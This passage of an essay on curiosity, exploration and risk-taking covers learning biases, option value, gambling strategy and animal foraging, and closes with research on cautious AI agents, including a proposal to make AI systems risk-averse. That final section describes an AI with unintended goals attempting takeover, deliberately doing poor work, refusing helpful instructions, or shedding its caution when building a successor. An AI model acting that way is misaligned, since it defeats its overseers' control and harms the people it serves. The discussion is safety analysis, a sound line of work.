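In their example, someone who lives in San Francisco is more curious about the weather there than in Kakamega, until she has to move to Kakamega for a job. Suppose γ is 1 for both cities. Before she plans to move, San Francisco might have p = 0.9 and c = 0.8, so Ω is 0.18. Kakamega might have p = 0.001 and c = 0, so Ω is 0.001. Once she knows she is moving, p for Kakamega rises to 0.9 and Ω rises with it.

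This reconciles two older theories, that people are most curious about what is new and that they are most curious about what they partly understand. If past encounters don't help predict future ones, Ω is highest for things the agent has never met. If the agent tends to meet the same things again, new things aren't worth much effort, and Ω is highest for things it knows moderately well, peaking at a confidence of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Dubey and Griffiths report that their experiments confirmed both predictions.

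They say they aren't claiming that human curiosity is rational. If useful knowledge is the goal, curiosity is a heuristic for reaching it, and like other heuristics, it can fail. Kidd and Hayden describe a study by Kang and colleagues in which people paid for the answers to trivia questions, even though they could have had the answers free at the end of the session. Paying is hard to justify as useful learning, but it may be reasonable for someone who wants to know the answer for its own sake and wants it immediately.

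If curiosity is only a heuristic for useful learning, a mind that could identify useful information in another way wouldn't need it. Nate Soares, who writes about AI safety, argues this in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He separates three things that people confuse: curiosity as something we enjoy and value for its own sake, curiosity as an evolved drive, and the behaviour itself, such as investigating a surprise until one can explain it. A mind with difficult goals probably needs the behaviour, but it could investigate because it had worked out that an explanation would help, without having the drive or caring about discovery. Likewise, a machine sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid trucks even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the coffee once a truck has hit it.

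One reader replied that a mind has to become clever before it can plan its own investigations, and that a drive to explore is a good way to get there. This is a plausible account of how learners develop, but it doesn't show that the drive is necessary. Another reader described a group of robots that explores even though no single robot is curious. Each one acts on a single guess about the world until the robot succeeds or breaks, and the others learn from the result.

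Soares's argument shows that a rational agent need not be curious, but it gives no reason to think that curiosity is irrational. Similarly, the fact that some people eat only for nourishment doesn't make it a mistake to enjoy food.

### Whether the curious like risk

Rhesus monkeys often prefer gambles to safer options in laboratory tasks, and Kidd and Hayden say that curiosity is a common explanation. A monkey that chooses the gamble learns its outcome. If the monkey gambles for that reason, curiosity makes it take more risks than it otherwise would, just as Nora accepts a losing bet to have her painting tested. Both would seem risk-seeking to anyone who considered only the payoffs.

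A curious person could still be neutral or even cautious about the payoffs. If her utility function for money were concave, she would rather pay a fixed fee for the test than bet for it, even if the fee were slightly higher than the bet's average cost. Nora's liking for a spread in beliefs isn't a liking for uncertainty either. If someone's confidence is x, her remaining doubt is x(1 − x), the amount by which her expected score falls short of 1. This is 0.25 before the test and 0.09 after it, whatever the result.

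The case is less clear for people who value finding out more than knowing. The essay on the dead-curious cat says that uncertainty along the way makes curiosity enjoyable, and that slot machines are in a sense more fun than games of skill because the player is purely curious about what will happen. Nora has no use for a slot machine, since playing only raises a question she could have avoided, but someone who enjoys the moment of discovery has a reason to create questions just to see them answered.

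Even she could watch other people play instead of betting. But the monkeys valued early news more when more juice was at stake, and people may be similar. If a roulette wheel bores a woman until her own money is on it, she may bet to make herself care where the ball lands, and not just to find out.

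## What caution fails to learn and what exploration can destroy

An agent that is indifferent to risk can still settle permanently on a safe option because of how it learns. Suppose a risky option pays 0 or 10 with equal chances, and a safe one always pays 4. A hundred people who want the highest average payoff, but don't know the odds, each try the risky option once. About fifty get 10 and stay with it. The other fifty get 0, conclude that the safe option is better and never go back, so they earn 4 a round instead of an average of 5.

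Those who got 10 overestimate the risky option at first, but they keep choosing it, and further results bring their estimate down towards 5. Those who got 0 underestimate it and stop choosing it, so they get no more results that could correct them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They argue that this kind of learning is biased against both risky and new options, so what looks like a dislike of risk or change may have nothing to do with anyone's tastes.

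Suppose that, instead of judging by a single try, each of these learners keeps a running average and leaves only when it falls below 4. Those who start with a 0 still leave at once, and some of the others leave later, for example after a 10 followed by two 0s. In the long run, about 75% leave. If the safe option paid 5, the same as the risky one's average, everyone would eventually leave, about 92% of them within a hundred tries.

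### Giving up on a good option

*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) shows theoretically that even a risk-neutral person who follows an optimal learning policy may come to prefer a sure thing to an uncertain option with the same average payoff.

An optimal learner can give up on the better option. Suppose a risky option is equally likely to be good, paying 10 half the time, or a dud that never pays. Each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the safe option is worth 40 in total and a good risky option is worth 50. Trying the risky option once, and returning to the safe one after a 0, is worth 40.75, so the learner should try it. After a 0, the probability that the option is good falls to a third and another try is worth only 39.2, so the learner should stop. Half the people who face a good option therefore abandon it after one try, though none of them has made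 a mistake. If each round counted for 99% as much as the one before, they should keep trying until they had seen four 0s in a row, and only one in sixteen would abandon a good option.

In March's 1996 simulations, learners could become risk-seeking as well as risk-averse. Denrell's theory connects risk-seeking with options that usually do well and occasionally do very badly. Suppose a risky option pays 5 nine times in ten and loses 5 otherwise. It pays 4 on average, the same as the safe option, but nine people in ten will prefer it after one try. The theory also implies that people take more risks if they can see what the option they rejected would have paid. The fifty who got a 0 would then find out that they had been unlucky.

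A learner can become biased against an option without abandoning it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), Denrell extends the theory to people who merely try an option less often when they think it is worse. Suppose an option is equally likely to pay 0 or 10, and someone tries it nine more times if her first result is 10 but only once more if it is 0. Her expected average is 5.5 over ten tries after a good start and 2.5 over two tries after a bad one. Across many such people, the average estimate is therefore 4, although the option's true average is 5 and each person simply averaged the results she saw.

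Denrell and March find that people are more willing to try risky and new things if they learn slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory, but that this also makes them persist with bad options. For example, someone who judges the option that pays 10 half the time by its first result has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If she drops it only after two bad results at the start, that chance falls to 25%. But if the option paid 10 only a fifth of the time, waiting for a second bad result would raise her chance of wrongly keeping it from 20% to 36%.

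The evidence that real people behave this way is mixed. In support, Denrell cites experiments on individual risk-taking, field data on company executives, and research on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who trusts too readily will soon be cheated and revise her opinion, but someone who trusts nobody won't find out how many people would have been honest. But Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, ran two experiments with options whose payoffs changed over time, and the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. Participants were most likely to choose the risky option after winning on it, less likely after losing on it, and least likely after playing safe. Perhaps a bad result puts people off less when they know the option may have improved since.

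People may also rely on too few results, which can have the opposite effect. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* considers an option whose worst result, a payoff of 0, comes up one time in five. People who judge by a few results will often not have seen the 0 and will overvalue the option, whereas the hot stove effect turns them against it after they get a 0.

Petra knew the odds and still took the sure $45, whereas someone who has learned to avoid a good option would change her mind if she knew the odds. Until then, she will probably think her caution is working, because she remembers the 0, gets her 4 every round, and never sees the payoffs she is missing.

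### Keeping options open

The people who gave up too soon missed out only on money they might have earned. But when a choice would do irreversible damage, an agent that expects to learn more has a reason to wait.

Suppose the forager's tribe can clear the grove and plant crops, which would yield 2 this year and 5 next year. If they leave the grove standing, they get nothing this year. Next year it will be worth 12 if the fruit is edible, which has a probability of 0.4, and nothing otherwise. They could also clear it next year and still get that year's 5. If they will know no more next year than they do now, they should clear it today, because that is worth 7 and waiting is worth 5. But if they will know by then whether the fruit is edible, they should wait, because waiting is worth 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8. If they could turn the field back into a grove, they should clear it now, because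 they would get this year's 2 and still have the 7.8.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made the general argument in 1974. Economists call the gain from staying free to act on later information an option value, and here it is 7.8 − 5 = 2.8. The tribe keeps the grove so that it can use what it learns, not because it is risk averse, since it values every unit of food equally.

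Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting to learn doesn't always favour keeping options open. Suppose a farmer has 100 units of grain, which she can eat this year or save and plant. Grain planted in the right one of two fields yields four times as much, and grain planted in the wrong one yields nothing. If she learns which field is right before planting, she gets 4 units for every unit she saved, but otherwise she does best to plant half in each field and get 2. Whether she saves more when she expects to learn depends on her utility function, even though eating grain is irreversible.

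| Utility of eating x units in a year | Grain saved if she won't learn | Grain saved if she will learn |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 67 | 80 |
| log x | 50 | 50 |
| −1/x | 41 | 33 |

The first farmer saves more seed because each unit will produce more. The third, who is the most risk-averse, saves less. She is anxious to avoid a hungry year, and once she knows where to plant, a small store of seed will be enough to prevent one.

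Waiting also helps only if the information will come anyway. If the tribe can learn about the fruit only by eating it, they can wait for years and know nothing more. Even a cautious agent with enough rounds left would give up a safe 5 a round to try an option with a 40% chance of always paying 10, because she could go back if it paid nothing. Now suppose the option kills her if it is bad. Over n rounds, trying it is worth 0.4 × 10n = 4n and playing safe is worth 5n, so she should refuse no matter how long she expects to live. A longer life gives her more time to use what she learns, but also more to lose. If a bad option killed her only half the time, she should try the option with four or more rounds left.

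### Mice and a strange object

An animal that meets something new has to weigh the same considerations. Shen et al., in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled an experiment in which Akiti and colleagues placed a new object in an arena that their mice already knew. Nothing in the arena was dangerous. All 26 mice began by approaching cautiously, nose first with the tail kept behind, and nine never approached in any other way. The other 17 switched to a more confident approach, letting the tail come closer to the object than the nose. Twelve of these, which Shen et al. call brave, investigated the object intensively and then lost some of their interest. The remaining five stayed steadily interested.

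In the model, a mouse at its nest can stay there or approach the object, either cautiously or confidently. Approaching earns it an exploration bonus, which represents the urge to investigate. The bonus runs down while the mouse is at the object and builds up again while it is away. A confident approach collects the bonus faster but makes the mouse more likely to die if a predator detects it. The mouse believes a predator is more likely to detect it the longer it stays, and revises this belief after every safe visit.

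Timidity can come from a mouse's initial beliefs about danger. Suppose two mice both start out thinking that a visit carries a 20% risk of detection, but the first is only as confident as if it had based this on five earlier visits, and the second as if it had based it on a hundred. After ten safe visits, the first mouse puts the risk at about 7% and the second at 18%. The timid mice in the study behaved like the second, and also began with higher estimates of the danger of long visits.

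It can also come from the mouse's attitude to risk, which the model represents by conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases, up to a chosen fraction of all cases. An agent that considers only the worst 75% of cases values a coin flip between $0 and $100 at $33, and one that considers only the worst half values it at $0.

Caution of either kind can sustain itself. A timid mouse's urge to investigate runs down before its fear does, so it soon goes back to the nest. When the urge returns, the mouse makes another short visit, which teaches it little about the danger of long ones. Shen et al. call this self-censoring. Unlike the people who got a 0, these mice have had no bad experience. They stay cautious only because they don't stay out long enough to lose their fear. The model predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually become confident, because each visit reassures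 it a little, but this could take a very long time and the experiment was too short to test it.

Shen et al. could not tell how much of a mouse's timidity came from its beliefs about danger and how much from risk aversion. A model with risk-neutral mice that differed in their beliefs fitted the behaviour as well as the full model did, while a model with identical beliefs and different attitudes to risk did not. The study therefore gives no firm reason to call the timid mice risk-averse. The full model also has nine adjustable quantities for each mouse and is fitted to a simplified summary of that mouse's visits, so its good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. One could separate the two explanations by letting mice learn about a real but small danger. A pessimistic mouse should relax once it knew the true risk, while a risk-averse one should remain wary.

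### Agents that try everything

A timid agent may never discover that it is safe. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that, under one assumption about the environment, an agent that always explores enough to find out will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

The agent chooses an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value of its behaviour is a weighted average of its expected rewards, with rewards in the distant future counting for less. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its value converges with probability 1 to the best value still available to it. This standard is lenient in that an agent caught in a trap meets it by doing as well as possible there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal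 Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that meets the standard and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the real environment leads to almost perfect rewards forever, an assumption they call No Heaven. Their theorem is that any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that could no longer reach anything dangerous would have lost many ordinary abilities too.

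The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only twelve times, although suitable occasions keep arising.
2. A program could simulate another environment that is exactly like the real one until the thirteenth try and then pays the maximum reward for ever. Because the agent never makes the thirteenth try, its experiences in the two environments are the same.
3. In the other environment, the agent could get a value of 1 whenever an occasion arises, but it settles for less. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts what we assumed about it. So it must go on trying every plan without end.
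4. If a plan has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives N separate tries with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which shrinks towards zero. If ε is one in a thousand, this is 37% after a thousand tries and about 0.005% after ten thousand.

A slightly weaker version holds for agents that need only be optimal on average over time. Many standard results about learning avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was and so recover from any mistake. In bandit problems, for example, a bad choice of slot machine doesn't limit the agent's later choices.

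The theorem's agent is doomed because it must eventually do as well as possible in every environment it can't rule out, however improbable. An agent that maximizes expected reward doesn't have to do this, so the theorem doesn't show that curiosity is fatal or that a rational agent will destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can always get a reward of ½, or try another action that gives 1 from some unknown time onward and nothing before then. The agent thinks it 50% likely that this time will never come, and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. At the start, trying the other action once is worth 0.5875 and ignoring it is worth 0.5, so the agent should try it. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so it should give up for good, even though it may then miss a better reward for ever, like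 the learners who gave up on a good risky option.

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something wonderful all the time. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle the question by jumping.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a person, and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. However, it is only as safe as the mentor's choices, and when it acts alone it simply maximizes expected reward.

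Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add a safeguard. Their agent considers its most probable hypotheses about the world, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these hypotheses.

Suppose such an agent is certain that roots are worth 0.5. It is 90% confident that the fruit is worth 0.9, 7% confident that it is worth 0.2, and 3% confident that it is worth nothing. The fruit's expected value is about 0.82. If β is 0.85, the agent considers only the first hypothesis and eats the fruit. If β is 0.95, it also considers the second, so it values the fruit at 0.2 and eats the roots.

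An agent like this rarely tries anything new, so it also has a mentor. It asks for help when it thinks the mentor might do much better, or when every plan might be worthless. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

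Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For a very broad class of such events, they prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause one is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true description of its world. The number c compares this with the initial probability of a second description, which is the same except that all rewards stop once the event happens. Until the event happens, the two descriptions fit the agent's experience equally well, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent can never dismiss the second. According to the second description, causing the event is worth nothing. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. Its designers don't need to know what the event is, or be able to describe it.

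If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, the designers must set β to 0.9999999 to bring the guarantee's limit down to 1%. They can raise w by letting the mentor act for a long time first. They must also trust the mentor not to cause a disaster. They can run the agent exactly as defined only with very simple sets of hypotheses, and its performance guarantees apply only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. The safety result also treats good surprises like bad ones. If nobody in the tribe has ever eaten the yellow-red fruit, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first, even if the fruit is delicious.

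### When losses end the game

Both of these agents are uncertain about how their world works. An agent that knows all the odds can still have a reason for caution if a loss might prevent it from choosing again. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent that tries to earn the largest total reward over a fixed number of rounds. Its budget rises with its gains and falls with its losses, and it must stop when the budget reaches zero.

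In one example, an AI assistant tries to satisfy a person who will end the conversation if the assistant's total falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

| Choice | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
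| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average. But if the assistant has a budget of 10 and only one round left, it can't lose more than 10, so it prefers the extremely detailed answer. If many rounds remain, it plays safe by asking for more detail. Asking eleven times can raise its budget from 10 to more than 20, but earns roughly 70 less than two successful detailed answers and nine moderate ones. The two detailed answers carry about a 10% risk of ending the conversation. With 200 rounds left, worth about 7 each, that risk lowers its expected earnings by roughly 135, which is more than the 70 it gives up by asking, so it should ask. With 50 rounds left, the risk lowers them by only about 33, so it should give the detailed answers.

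Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the option with the highest average reward. With a small budget, it tends to be cautious when it has a long future and reckless when it has a short one, even though it values every unit of reward equally throughout. This resembles the advice to protect your wealth for the sake of long-run growth, but here the caution follows directly from maximizing the expected total reward.

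The recklessness is a problem for anyone who bears the losses that the agent escapes. Making the worst outcome −1,000 instead of −100 wouldn't deter the assistant in its last round, because it would still lose only 10. To deter it, its employer would have to make the safe choice more rewarding. The model leaves out learning, so it doesn't cover how the assistant should behave if it also had to find out what people like.

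### Letting someone else go first

An agent that can learn from others can avoid some of the losses from both caution and exploration. Suppose ten people each try the option that pays 0 or 10 and pool their results. There is about a 17% chance that their average falls below 4 and they wrongly prefer the safe option, compared with 50% for someone who judges by one try. With a hundred people, the chance is less than 2%.

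This works only if they all try the option before anyone decides. Suppose instead that they choose in turn, and each person takes the safe option if the average of all the earlier results is below 4. The group then behaves exactly like one person keeping a running average, so about three quarters of such groups would eventually abandon the better option. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a similar collective hot stove effect, in which the asymmetry appears in a group's shared opinion of an option.

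Learning from others matters most when a mistake is fatal. We saw that an agent shouldn't try an option with a 60% chance of killing her, no matter how many rounds she has left. But suppose a tribe of a hundred people has ten rounds left, and one of them tries the fruit while the others watch. If it is good, everyone eats it from the second round on. If it is deadly, the other ninety-nine go on eating roots. Each watcher can expect 68 units of food, compared with 50 from eating only roots, but the taster can expect only 40, so each member of the tribe should prefer that someone else taste the fruit.

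## When a preference for safety conflicts with an agent's goals

Whether an option is safe depends on what the agent needs from it. Roots are the safe food for the tribe only because people can live on them. If everyone would starve on roots before spring, the fruit would be safer, even with a 60% chance of being deadly.

A woman has $20 and must repay a debt of $40 tonight. Her only way to raise money is to bet on red at a roulette wheel, where she wins the amount she stakes with probability 18/38 and otherwise loses it. Anything less than $40 is as useless to her as nothing. She could bet $1 at a time until she has $40 or nothing, which seems cautious because each loss is small, or she could bet the whole $20 on one spin.

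Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the best strategy for this kind of problem in a book they published in 1965. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, explains their results. Let p be the chance of winning a bet and q the chance of losing it. Someone who starts with x dollars, bets $1 at a time and stops when she has a dollars or nothing will reach her target with probability

((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1)

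or x/a if the bets are fair. The formula also covers larger bets if we count her money in units of one bet. Her chances of getting the $40 are as follows.

| Size of each bet | Roulette (18/38) | Fair coin | 60% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10.8% | 50% | 99.97% |
| $5 | 39.6% | 50% | 83.5% |
| $10 | 44.8% | 50% | 69.2% |
| $20 | 47.4% | 50% | 60% |

At the roulette table, she should bet all $20 at once. Since she ends up with either $40 or nothing, her chance of reaching $40 is the average amount she ends with divided by $40. Every dollar she bets loses about 5 cents on average, so she should bet as few dollars in total as possible. A single $20 bet loses $1.05 on average, while betting $1 at a time takes about 298 bets and loses an average of $15.66. If she had a 60% chance of winning each bet, every dollar she bet would gain 20 cents on average, so she should bet small amounts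 and keep playing.

Dubins and Savage proved that when the odds are even or against you, no strategy does better than bold play, which means staking all you have or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less. Bold play can look restrained. With $30, the woman would stake only $10 and keep $20 for a second attempt, and she would succeed 72% of the time. Other strategies can do equally well. With $15, she could stake it all or stake $5 to try to reach $20 first, and either plan would succeed about 34% of the time.

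The theorem applies only if the target stays fixed and she can bet as much as she likes. According to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, bold play is not always best if the casino limits the size of bets. In *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, Chen, Shepp and Zame found that bold play may also not be best when a gambler's debt to a loan shark grows each time he bets, even though one would expect the growing debt to make haste more important.

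The woman doesn't need to like risk to stake everything. Her utility is 1 if she gets the $40 and 0 if she doesn't, so her expected utility equals her chance of getting it. If she bets $1 at a time because small bets feel safer, her chance is less than a quarter of what it would be if she staked everything.

### Gambling to survive the night

Some animals face a similar problem. A small bird in winter can't feed in the dark, so by dusk it must have enough energy to last until morning. Suppose it can feed in either of two places that provide the same amount of food on average, but the amount varies more in one than in the other. Under the energy budget rule, which Stephens formalized in 1981, the bird should choose the more variable place if it expects to fall short, and the steadier place if it expects to have enough.

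If the amount of food the bird finds follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the bird needs c to survive, its chance of surviving is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (c − m)/s. A larger s lowers this threshold when m is less than c, making survival more likely, and raises it when m is greater than c, making survival less likely.

Suppose both places provide 8 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1 at the steady place and 4 at the variable one. A bird that needs 10 units has a 2% chance of surviving if it feeds at the steady place and a 31% chance at the variable one. If it needs only 6 units, its chances are 98% at the steady place and 69% at the variable one.

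Autzen (2023) points out in *The two faces of risk* that the hungry bird seeks risk in the economists' sense when it chooses the variable place, because the results there are more spread out. But it avoids risk in the everyday sense, because this choice makes it less likely to die. The woman who stakes her $20 on one spin does the same.

Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, describe an animal that needs a certain amount of food to survive and a larger amount to breed as well. Suppose it needs 4 units to survive, which is worth 5 in expected offspring, and 6 units to breed too, which raises the value to 7. If it gets 5 units for certain, it survives without breeding, for a value of 5. If it has an even chance of 4 or 6 units, it survives either way and may breed, so the average value is 6. If it has an even chance of 2 or 8, it may starve, and the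 average value is only 3.5. It should therefore prefer the moderate gamble to both the sure thing and the larger gamble. Hurly used a model of this kind to explain why rufous hummingbirds in an experiment preferred food sources of intermediate variability.

Danger from other causes can also make gambling worthwhile. An animal with plenty of food has little reason to fear starvation, but a predator might kill it before it breeds. Autzen describes a model in which such an animal should choose the more variable food source to improve its chance of breeding soon.

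### How well the prediction has held up

The first experiments supported the energy budget rule. As *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts, Caraco and colleagues gave yellow-eyed juncos a choice between a feeder that always provided the same number of seeds and one that varied around the same average. The birds preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it. *Intersection of effort and risk* reports that juncos also switched to variable feeders when the temperature fell and they needed more food, but it cites a study by Brito e Abreu and Kacelnik as evidence against the rule.

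Later results have been less favourable to the rule. Houston and Rosenström cite a review by Kacelnik and El Mouden, in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch between steady and variable amounts of food. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice with free access to food and water were indifferent to risk when the reward was sugar solution. They became clearly risk-averse when deprived of either food or water, the opposite of what the rule predicts if "short of energy" just means hungry. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable patches when they could move quickly between patches and were indifferent when travel took longer. They became more tolerant of risk when food was harder to get, but didn't prefer it.

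Some of these failures may come from applying the rule too broadly. Houston and Rosenström point out that low reserves alone aren't a reason to gamble. The bird should gamble because it will die tonight if it gets only the average amount. A hungry mouse that can expect another meal tomorrow may have no reason to. They add that researchers' predictions may not capture the complicated natural environment the animal evolved for.

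The order of animals' choices poses a more direct difficulty. If a bird needs to gamble to survive, it needs to even more after a bad result, so it shouldn't switch to the steady option. Yet rats, monkeys and people often return to a variable option after a win and leave it after a loss. This would be expected if they were learning which option to trust, as in the hot stove effect, rather than working out whether they had enough to survive. The calculation about the bird is still correct, but many animals don't seem to use it when they choose.

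### A researcher chooses a project

A person's goals are usually harder to identify than a bird's. Leila, a researcher, has three years of funding and two possible projects. The safe one applies a familiar method to new data and is sure to produce four papers. The uncertain one tests a hypothesis of her own, which has a 40% chance of being right. She would get eight papers if it is right and one if it is wrong, for an average of 3.8. The safe project therefore has a higher average and no variation. But if her department gives permanent posts only to people with at least six papers, she has no chance of getting a post if she chooses the safe project.

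Suppose the department requires only three papers. Leila chooses the safe project because she doesn't want to risk losing the post. To test whether this caution serves her goal, she should work out how soon she would get a result from the uncertain project, what she would learn from it and whether she could change course afterwards. She finds that she would know within a year whether her hypothesis was right. If it was wrong, she could return to the safe project and still finish with three papers. She would get the post either way, and the uncertain project would produce 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 papers on average.

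If the post and the papers are all she cares about, she should now change her mind, because her caution was a habit that worked against her goals. She needn't abandon the habit, but she should learn to recognize cases in which she can try something and go back. The same test would support her caution if she couldn't change projects midway, because she would then lose the post 60% of the time by choosing the uncertain project.

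She may understand all this and still prefer the safe project because she wants a career in which she never has to wonder whether a year's work will be wasted. Caution is then one of her goals. She will write fewer papers on average, but she isn't making a mistake, because papers aren't all she wants.

To check that this is a real preference and not an excuse for the habit, she can decide in advance how many papers she would give up to avoid a year of doubt. Suppose the figure is 1.5. She should still choose the safe project here, because the uncertain one offers only one more paper on average. But if her hypothesis had a 60% chance of being right, the uncertain project would produce six papers on average, two more than the safe one, and she should take it. If she refused again and said that avoiding the doubt was worth 2.5 papers, she would be changing the figure to fit her choice.

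She can also ask whether she would take a pill that stopped the doubt from bothering her. If she would, the doubt is an unpleasant side effect, and she has a reason to look for other ways to relieve it. If she would refuse because she wants to be someone who doesn't gamble with her career, she values caution for its own sake.

Now suppose she doesn't mind the doubt but can't change projects midway. She wants the post, and she also wants to know whether her hypothesis is right, whatever the answer does for her career. She can check that she really has both goals by imagining that one will be met whatever she chooses. Would she choose the safe project if another laboratory were about to settle the question and tell her the answer? Would she choose the uncertain one if the department guaranteed her the post? If she answers yes to both, she wants security and discovery, and has to decide how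 much of one to give up for the other. If she would insist on the uncertain project even with the answer on its way, she may want the credit or the excitement more than the knowledge.

Suppose the post is worth 100 to her and the answer is worth 30. The safe project gives her the post for certain, so it is worth 100. The uncertain project gives her the answer whether or not her hypothesis is right, but only a 40% chance of the post, so it is worth 40 + 30 = 70. If these are her only options, she should choose the safe project, even though it means giving up the answer.

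Leila may be able to pursue both the post and the answer to her question. Suppose she could run a small pilot study alongside the safe project. The pilot would have an even chance of answering her question, but the time it took would lower her chance of getting the post to 95%. This plan is worth 95 + 15 = 110, more than either project alone. A colleague who valued the answer at 120 should choose the uncertain project, which would be worth 160 to him, while the plan with the pilot would be worth 155. Leila and her colleague disagree about how much the answer matters, and neither has to be irrational.

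### Building caution into an AI system

Leila can ask herself what she wants, but the developers of an AI system may not know what goals it has acquired in training. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that they train it to be risk-averse about resources, such as money and computing power, whatever its final goals are. It would, for example, prefer a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100. An AI with goals that its developers didn't intend might otherwise try to seize control even if it would probably fail, because it had little to lose. A risk-averse AI would prefer a modest but reliable payment that it could spend on those goals.

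Forethought recommends aiming for the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. The sure $40 then has a utility of 0.330, and the half chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.316. Utility never exceeds 1, so even a 50% chance of controlling the universe is worth no more than 0.5. If failed rebels get nothing, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Spread out as a wage, with the future discounted at 10% a year, this is about ten cents a day. The woman with the square-root curve became bolder as she grew richer, but an AI with this function makes the same choices between gambles at any level of wealth.

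Forethought argues that such an AI could still be useful. Hedge funds design bonuses so that traders who are cautious with their own money will take more risks with the fund's, and developers could pay an AI in a similar way. Payment might also persuade an AI with unwanted goals to stop deliberately doing poor work. If doing a task well lowered the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, the risk-averse AI would want $1.99 in return, while a risk-neutral one would want almost 2% of the universe.

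Too much caution would cause a different problem. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With the function above, it cooperates. If the 0.01 in the formula were 0.1, it would choose the safer option, stealing, which would have an expected utility of 0.63, compared with 0.51 for cooperating.

Caution could also conflict with good goals. Forethought imagines an AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly but would slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Forethought therefore advises developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare without limits, and thinks the risk aversion fits better with following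 instructions within set rules.

One reader doubted that developers could make a superintelligent system risk-averse, because nobody knows how to give such a system any chosen set of preferences. The reader added that anyone who could make it risk-averse should also be able to give it the right goals. Forethought replies that risk aversion is easier to instil than the right goals, because many degrees of it would be enough and developers can readily check whether the AI has chosen the right gamble.

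Another critic would rather have AI systems that attempt a takeover early, while they are likely to fail, because a failed attempt would warn people. A coauthor of the proposal replied that an AI would probably try only if it had some real chance of success, and that developers could get similar evidence more safely by giving a risk-averse AI money and seeing what it bought.

The AI might also reject its caution on reflection. In a separate discussion of risk-averse AI, one commenter argued that an agent might abandon its caution when it designed a successor, because it would then be choosing a policy for many decisions. Suppose pressing a button wins $1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise loses $1. A cautious agent might refuse to press it once but accept a hundred presses, which gain $20 on average. It would then have a reason to build a successor that pressed the button. Another commenter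 replied that the agent could apply its caution to whole policies from the start.

Forethought answers that an agent with its recommended function never has this reason to change, because if it rejects a bet, it also rejects any number of independent copies of that bet. This is correct, but it makes the agent extremely cautious. It would turn down Samuelson's coin flip and also a hundred such flips, although the hundred would almost certainly leave it richer.

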